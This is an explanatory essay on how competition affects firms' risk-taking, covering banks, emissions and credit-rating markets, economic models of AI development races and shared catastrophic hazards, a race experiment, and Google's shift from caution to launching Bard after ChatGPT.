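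*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2005) examined competition and risk at about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and at banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. This conflicts with the franchise-value account, though concentration is not the same as protection from new competitors. A market may be concentrated because weak banks have merged or closed, and the only bank in a town may still face the threat of a second one opening.

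*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which competition makes banks more prudent but less stable. Thinner margins bring a bank closer to failure, so it may choose safer loans. But they also leave it less profit to absorb losses, and this effect is larger.

Across the pooled studies, competition does not reliably make banks riskier. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended on researchers' data, methods, and definitions of competition and stability. The average effect was too small to matter economically. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, confirmed this and found the same in 35 further studies. The comparison of nineteenth-century towns is still the closest match to the question here, because it isolates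 how incumbents respond when entry becomes easier. Those incumbents became less cautious.

### Entrants with little to lose

An incumbent's franchise value may fall when a rival arrives, but a new firm has hardly any to begin with. It has no older products whose customers could leave, and it cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Shavell showed that this limit on damages weakens a firm's incentive to take care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

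In the running example, the launch date depends on how much the firm would lose in a disaster. In the table, each firm is alone in the market and would earn the same 100 from the new product.

| Firm's loss in a disaster | Launch (year) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.9 | 6.25% |
| 200 | 4.6 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |

Each time the potential loss halves, the firm launches about 2.3 years earlier. If a start-up has only 50 to lose, it launches immediately, at a 50% risk, even without rivals.

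The start-up would be more careful if a disaster also ended the new product. It would then stand to lose 150, including the product's value of 100, and would wait until year 3.7, when the risk is 16.7%. A promising product therefore gives even a new firm some franchise value. But the start-up has less reason to be careful if it expects imitators to take most of the profit.

The incumbent's response depends on whose customers the start-up takes. Suppose the start-up has launched and will keep 80% of the new market, and the incumbent learns nothing about the hazard from watching it. The incumbent can now earn only 20 from the new product, while a disaster would still cost it 400. It therefore has less reason to hurry and waits until year 12.3, when the risk is 1.25%.

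Suppose the start-up's product also takes 15 a year from the incumbent's older products until the incumbent offers its own version. Launching is then worth 170 to the incumbent because it recovers those sales, and the incumbent launches at year 5.2 with a 10.6% chance of disaster. It is less cautious than a lone firm would be, but still far more cautious than the start-up. It would match the start-up immediately only if launching were worth 800, twice the combined value of the new market and its older business. A large incumbent that copies a reckless start-up immediately has therefore probably changed its estimate of the risk, or its managers are responding to something other than profit.

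### When customers want the firm to be careless

Competition can also raise the gain from taking a risk. Many governments require motorists to have their exhaust emissions tested and license private garages to do it. Motorists want their cars to pass, while everyone who breathes the exhaust bears the harm. A garage without competitors wins no customers by passing a dirty car, but once there is another garage nearby, a strict one can lose both the test and the owner's repair work. Strictness here is a legal duty rather than voluntary restraint, but the commercial pressure is similar.

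*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28,001,355 vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. To check that differences between the cars did not explain this, the study compared cars that took different tests. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could cheat by testing a cleaner car instead. From 2004, newer cars had a computerised test that was harder to manipulate. Competition raised pass rates more for the cars whose results were easier to fake.

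New facilities were more likely than incumbents to become lenient when they faced competition. Bennett and colleagues link this to their small customer bases and low chances of survival. The start-up in the example launches first for the same reasons. The state fixes the price of a test, so a new garage cannot attract drivers with a discount.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that one more competitor within 0.2 miles of a New York garage raised a car's chance of passing inspection by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%. Their explanation is that most garages there already had several rivals and were already lenient, so one more rival made little difference. The effect should be large when a monopoly ends.

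Barahona and colleagues tested how competition affects vehicle inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. About half of the areas had only one firm. Between 2013 and 2024, the government increased the number of firms in 13 areas. The study followed more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old and compared the same vehicles and the same firms before and after entry. A new competitor raised a vehicle's chance of passing at an incumbent firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for smog tests rose from 90% to about 95%, so incumbents rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The effect was strongest where the incumbent had been a monopolist, and further competitors added little.

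Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new firm opened, apparently because incumbents wanted to be known for easy tests by the time drivers had a choice. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%. The two firms in a new duopoly would do better if both stayed strict, since they split the same drivers either way and a lenient firm risks losing its licence. But neither can rely on the other to stay strict.

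Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay. The company prefers a high rating, but investors suffer if the rating is wrong. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the other two gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default.

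This evidence is less secure than the evidence from Chile because Fitch did not enter markets at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's market share and found no relation to ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

### When buyers can see the danger

Competition should make products safer if buyers can observe the risk and would bear the harm themselves. Suppose a fault would cost the buyer $1,000, and a design change costing $6 cuts the chance of a fault from 2% to 1%. The change is worth $10 to the buyer, so a firm that adopts it can charge $8 more and still win customers from a rival that keeps the old design. A monopolist could also charge more for the safer design, but if it kept the old one, it would lose only the buyers who chose to go without the product.

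If buyers cannot see the difference, the same change adds $6 to the firm's costs and brings in no extra revenue, and a rival that skips it can charge less. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies that link competition to fuller shelves, prompter delivery and better product features, all of which customers can easily see.

The Chilean inspections covered both kinds of risk. Car exhaust mostly harms other people, and air quality worsened when competition made the smog tests lenient. Worn brakes endanger the driver, and Barahona and colleagues found no evidence of more accidents even though the safety tests became equally lenient. They suggest that drivers may learn about a fault during the inspection even if the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. The comparison is only suggestive, because many other things affect accidents and a small increase would be hard to detect.

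Buyers who would bear the harm may still fail to keep a firm cautious if they cannot judge the risk. In the nineteenth-century towns, easier entry led banks to take more risk even though depositors had no insurance and could lose their savings. Those depositors had good reason to choose a careful bank, but checking a bank's loans takes effort, and whoever does the work shares the benefit with the other depositors.

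## When one firm's disaster would hit every firm

The disasters discussed so far harm only the firm that causes them and the people they injure. In some industries, a disaster would harm every firm, whichever one caused it. A shared hazard is the risk of such a disaster. After an accident at one nuclear power station, for example, a government may close stations that other companies run safely.

When a disaster would ruin every firm, each firm has a reason to take risks itself but also a reason to want all of them to be careful. Suppose three identical firms each expect future profits worth 100. Any of them can skip a safety test and take 5 in profit from the other two, but this adds three percentage points to the chance of a disaster that ruins all three. A firm that skips the test gains 5 and bears only 3 of the 9 in expected losses it causes, so each firm skips it. No firm then gains customers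 and each has an expected loss of 9, so all three would be better off if they all kept testing.

### How a shared loss speeds up the launch

In the running example so far, the first firm to launch gets 80 of the market and the follower gets 20. If there is a disaster at launch, the leader loses 400 and the follower loses nothing. The table shows what happens when the follower also loses something in the leader's disaster. As before, each firm keeps setting an earlier launch date than the other until leading is worth no more than following.

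| Follower's loss if the leader has a disaster | First launch (year) | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 15% | 13.4 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 20% | 0 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 30% | −33.7 |
| 280 | 0 | 50% | −120 |

Fear of a disaster offsets the leader's larger market share only insofar as the leader would lose more than the follower, and that gap narrows as the follower's loss grows. When the follower would lose 100 in a disaster, racing eliminates all the profit. At 200, both firms expect to lose money, but neither would do better by letting the other go first.

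If the follower would lose the full 400, leading is worth more than following at every date, so the firms launch immediately, however large the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It assumes the winner takes everything and finds that competitors launch early, as if the risk did not exist.

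The same two firms would each earn 14.9 if they could commit to launching together at year 9.2, when the risk is 3.1%. An agreement is therefore worth far more to them than it would be if a disaster could hurt only the leader. Whether they can reach one without a contract depends on how many rivals there are, what each knows about the others, and whether a firm can respond when a rival speeds up.

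### The number of rivals and what they know

Most later work on AI races responds to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

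A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters, and when it is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the extra danger costs it d. The gain and the cost balance when

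s = μ ÷ (e × n).

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster. The table shows the risk for the same values when the teams know more.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
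| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak lowers its safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. If the lead is small, the team must drop most of its precautions to keep the second-strongest team from overtaking it.

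Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model and finds that public knowledge is generally safer, because rivals may learn that they are far apart and then compete less. The exception is a race in which a small advantage decides the winner.

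Economists also disagree about whether a third or fourth rival makes matters worse. Polborn introduces the question with the Manhattan Project. In 1942, physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction that would destroy all life. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first preferred losing the war to taking that risk. He agreed to continue after calculations put the chance at slightly under three in a million, a precision Polborn calls fantasy.

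*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every firm fields its own version of the technology and the least careful firm determines the risk for all of them. A firm that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up equally careless, at a level that depends only on the firm that most wants to win. If a small technical edge is enough to decide the contest, all the firms drop their restrictions entirely, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

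In this model, a lone developer is safer than any group of rivals. But when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two rivals are more dangerous than a larger group, because loosening the restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins when there are many competitors. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the pressure to loosen the restrictions is about a third lower with five firms than with two.

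Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a different result by assuming that each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. The industry's total resources are fixed, and when more firms share them, a larger portion goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, as both firms do in the lower rows of the first table. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

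The two results conflict only about the effect of adding rivals once a market already has competition. Both imply that development becomes more dangerous when a monopolist faces its first competitor.

### When profit-seeking firms slow down together

In these models a firm makes one choice and cannot react to what its rival does afterwards. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They ask when such firms would practise pacing without any government requiring it. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

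Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

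A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If A is the firm's capability and B is its rival's, its profit is

e^(αA − βB), where e is about 2.718.

When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. When both pace along the threshold, it grows at only g(α − β). Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but removes the danger. Two firms level on the threshold both prefer pacing if the danger of racing is larger than this loss of growth.

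A firm loses more by slowing down alone, because its own growth falls while its rival keeps taking profit from it at the full rate. Its loss is (1 − g)α, which gives a second, higher cutoff. Since the danger rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising danger.

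| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race. Firms level on the threshold cannot keep pacing. |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria. |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and universal racing is not. |

One of their examples sets α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is 20 years, racing adds 10% a year to a firm's profit, a racing rival takes away 5% a year, and the discount rate is 15% a year. The effective hazard is 4.5% a year, and the cutoffs are 2.5% and 5%.

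On this scale, if the firms are tied, pacing together is worth 8.0 years of current profit to each, and racing is worth 6.9. A firm on the threshold with a two-year lead could slow to half speed and let its rival catch up over four years. If the rival then joined it in pacing, the plan would be worth 7.4 years of profit, more than racing from the start. If the rival raced throughout and the leader had to start racing again, the plan would be worth 6.8, slightly less than racing from the start. With the same firms and the same danger, the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do once they are level.

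Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows. Firms then no longer all race, because a firm with a lead can hold the whole frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. In the running example, a cautious firm could not prevent the danger, because its rival would launch anyway. A larger shared loss therefore makes the launch earlier there, where a single launch cannot be undone, but makes restraint more likely in this model, where a leader can pause and restart development.

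The model implies that firms race when the danger to their profits is modest, so a more dangerous technology may be handled more carefully. That danger can still be serious for everyone else, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about lost profits. Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If the safety threshold rose at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. More patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the high risks that come later in a long race.

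Whether a firm races also depends on where it starts. A firm already far above the threshold would have to stay paused for a long time, while the danger from its existing systems continued. If it is far enough above the threshold, it keeps racing even if its rival is willing to pace.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

An AI developer can use a model internally for months before customers or competitors see it. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability is visible to rivals or affects profits and risk. Suppose two firms are pacing, each ready to race if it catches the other racing. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead throughout the lag and keeps it after its rival notices and starts to race. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, which makes speeding up in secret more tempting.

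Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives. The table uses the 20-year scale given earlier and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a hazard that stays constant above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 1.8 years |
| 3.5% | 3.9 years |
| 4.5% | 12.2 years |
| 5% or more | Any length |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is 3% a year, a firm would cheat if it could hide its progress for two years, but at 4.5% it would cheat only if it could hide its progress for more than twelve.

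In the preemption races described earlier, secrecy slowed firms down because neither knew that the other was about to finish. Armstrong and colleagues also found that ignorance was safer. In both settings, firms had no shared understanding that they would hold back, so they used information mainly to decide when to hurry. Firms that are holding back together need information to check that the others are still doing so. Hiding progress may therefore make an open race less dangerous but harder to end.

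The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because it leaves out disasters caused by systems that are still secret, and a real developer's internal system might cause one.

### How much speed the contest explains

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically, with three AI developers. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It also does safety research at a fixed rate, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three.

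| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

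The common rule, the single research share that would maximise the three labs' combined payoff, nearly halts capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, most of the reduction in risk would disappear.

The gap between racing and the common rule has two causes. One is the hazard externality, meaning that each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The other is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. A month's delay lowers a racing lab's future payoff by about 0.25% through discounting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning. Because the lab bears only a third of the hazard, it accepts the delay only if this cuts the industry's total hazard over the period by three times that combined loss, about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, slowing down doesn't worsen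 any lab's odds of winning and the labs count the whole hazard, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

The share of the extra risk each cause explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe, while removing it after the hazard externality closes 39%. The two causes amplify each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard has less reason to hold back in chasing the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

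One lab's restraint lowers the risk much less than a rule for all labs would. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's numbers, if one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and that drop is 27% of the drop the common rule would achieve.

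More safety research also helps less without a limit on speed. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would spend 75% on capability and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same level of safety research, a common rule limiting speed would reduce it to 4.1%. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed.

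Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and the group would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also use what they publish.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest in the model to produce that share. Because the racing speed is an input, only the slower cases are results of the model. Gan leaves out what labs earn from customers during the period and what the public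 gains from better AI.

Other inputs change how much the contest explains. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed racing speed. The finding that one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule rests on the simpler fact that rivals not bound by the rule still want the prize.

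### An experiment with an idealised race

These models assume that firms calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

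In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more in the round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

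Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward a small lead. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and both players always choose safe development. They tie, and each earns 59 points. If one player instead chooses unsafe development once, that player wins the race but faces a 10% chance of a setback, and has an expected score of about 99 points.

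Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose it 64% of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

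The researchers found the pattern that gave the study its title while looking for other explanations. In their main analysis, the strongest predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. After an opponent had chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the model specification. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time. The relationship was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had planned beforehand.

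The evidence that lagging players took more risks is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26%, and being behind raised them correspondingly. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers did not control for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences also found slightly more unsafe choices by players who were ahead.

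The experiment is stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them take risks. Even the evidence for copying is correlational, since both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the game so far. Each participant also decided alone and played for small sums, whereas a company's decisions involve managers, lawyers and engineers.

A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, so it did not test how competitors handle a shared hazard. Every participant also had a rival from the first round, so the experiment cannot show whether the same people would have been more careful alone.

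## How an entrant's launch shifts the accepted standard: chatbots, face recognition and robotaxis

A cautious firm can learn from a rival's launch how many people want the product and how regulators, journalists and customers react when it fails, which the firm could never learn from its own tests. The rival also takes the first criticism, so the public may forgive the same faults in a later product. Anyone inside the firm who wants to launch can now argue that the risk will exist whether or not the firm launches. These effects don't depend on a first-mover advantage, so a rival's launch can weaken caution even where nobody needs to race.

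The lone firm in the running example would earn 100 from its launch and lose 400 in a disaster, including 300 in lost business. The table shows how its best launch date changes after a rival launches. The table ignores the customers the rival takes, to isolate the effect of what the firm learns.

| What the rival's launch changes | Launch (year) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9 | 6.25% |
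| The market turns out to be worth 160 | 5.4 | 10% |
| A disaster would now cost only 200 in lost business | 6.0 | 8.3% |
| Both of the above | 4.4 | 13.3% |
| The hazard turns out to be a quarter of the firm's estimate | 2.3 | 6.25% |

A firm brings its launch forward most when it learns that the hazard is smaller than it thought, and it does so without accepting more risk. If it learns instead that demand or public tolerance is higher than it thought, it accepts more risk even though the product is no safer.

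A rival can also make failure more expensive, because disappointed customers can switch to it. If the lost business rose from 300 to 400, the firm would wait until year 7.7. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the public sees the fault as one firm's mistake or as common to all such products.

The argument that the risk exists anyway is sound when a firm's product would mostly replace a rival's and is no more dangerous, but weak when the product would expose people the rival does not reach. In December 2022, ChatGPT had just passed one million users, while billions of people used Google's search engine, according to a CNBC story that Newsio (2022) carried. If Google had given one billion of them an equally unreliable chatbot, it would have exposed about a thousand times as many people as ChatGPT had reached.

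### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, started a chatbot as a side project around 2018, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report on Fox Business. Google described the chatbot, then called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted a limited release like the one OpenAI had given its GPT-2 model. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

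Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern chatbots, joined the project, and the team renamed the system LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. De Freitas and Shazeer asked for a public demonstration, but executives refused. Pichai asked the pair to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.

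Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered launching a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside Google. In August 2022 Google let the public try a limited version through an app called AI Test Kitchen. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), Lemoine also said that Google had planned a full release by the end of that year.

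Other large companies had reasons to be nervous. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in less than a day, after users provoked it into making racist remarks. Meta released its Blenderbot chatbot three months before ChatGPT, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people found it boring "because it was made safe". In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and biased output. ChatGPT, which also made things up, appeared the same month and attracted more than a million users in five days. A Google employee told the newspaper that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents. Galactica was meant for scientists, who are less forgiving of invented facts, so the two launches are not fully comparable. Still, an incumbent could reasonably have concluded from them that the public would judge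 the same mistake more harshly if a large company made it.

### Code red

At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it already had LaMDA. Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's AI head, replied that mistakes would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers. Dean cited "reputational risk" and said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", Entrepreneur reported. He also said ChatGPT "strikes a need that people seem to have". Google's own tests had not shown this demand.

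Google's leaders declared a "code red" the same month. Bloomberg's April 2023 investigation, republished in full by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. The employees said that Google's leaders became willing to take more risk and decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

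In January 2023 The New York Times described a presentation in which Google planned a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that only "trusted testers" could use Bard at first. Google opened it to some of the public on 21 March.

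One employee who tried Bard before its public release called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said that some of its scuba-diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 employees saw a colleague's message asking Google not to launch Bard, and many agreed. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Both groups may have been right, since Bard could be safer than its rivals and still fall short of the standard Google had set before they appeared.

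NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that Google would have launched its chatbot a few months later "in a different world". He said the chatbot still carried a lot of risk, but ChatGPT's release excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by months rather than years, which fits Lemoine's account of a release planned for 2022. But Pichai was speaking nearly three years later, about a launch his own reviewers had opposed.

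### How the power to refuse moved

Jen Gennai ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, which assessed new products against the company's AI principles. In December 2022 she told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai said a product might not need 99% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and that 80 or 85% could be enough for a launch.

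Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai recalled him saying, "This is the company priority". By her account, he then asked for their concerns and told them to get in line. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints the Times report.

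In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard. People familiar with the process told the Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputes this. She said she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the analysis, and that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg she passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

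Her own account shows that calling the product an "experiment" softened public criticism and reduced the reviewers' judgement to advice. The people who would be held responsible for a delay then decided whether the product was ready.

It is less clear how much power the reviewers lost. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, some cloud business and certain sensitive topics. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until 2020, said people who warned of harm had never had real power. Executives had refused to release Meena and LaMDA to the public, and they could reverse those decisions whenever they chose.

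Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had become less cautious before ChatGPT's public release. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, and in October the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. It laid off the rest in March 2023. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things "that can be fixed later". He believed that the first company to launch wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks.

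That belief looks doubtful now. In December 2025 Altman declared his own code red because Google's Gemini models were gaining on ChatGPT. Gemini had 650 million monthly users that October, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), and a billion by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A lead of weeks did not secure the market for OpenAI. But Google released its public chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT, so this does not show how much a two-year delay would have hurt Google.

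### Was Google protecting its search revenue?

Another possible explanation is that Google's caution had little to do with harm. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue from search advertising. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for advertisements and fewer reasons to click on them. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, written soon after ChatGPT's launch, concluded that Google had little incentive to change search until it had solved that problem. In the same article, Lemoine predicted that Google would "bite the bullet" and release LaMDA if a competitor became a real threat, as it later did.

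The replacement effect explains why Google did not hurry to put a chatbot into search, but it explains the earlier refusals less well. Executives blocked a demonstration for outsiders and another through Google Assistant, which people mostly used for tasks such as checking the weather. Neither would have displaced many searches. Meta had no search advertising to protect and still made Blenderbot cautious. In a December 2025 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had underinvested in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

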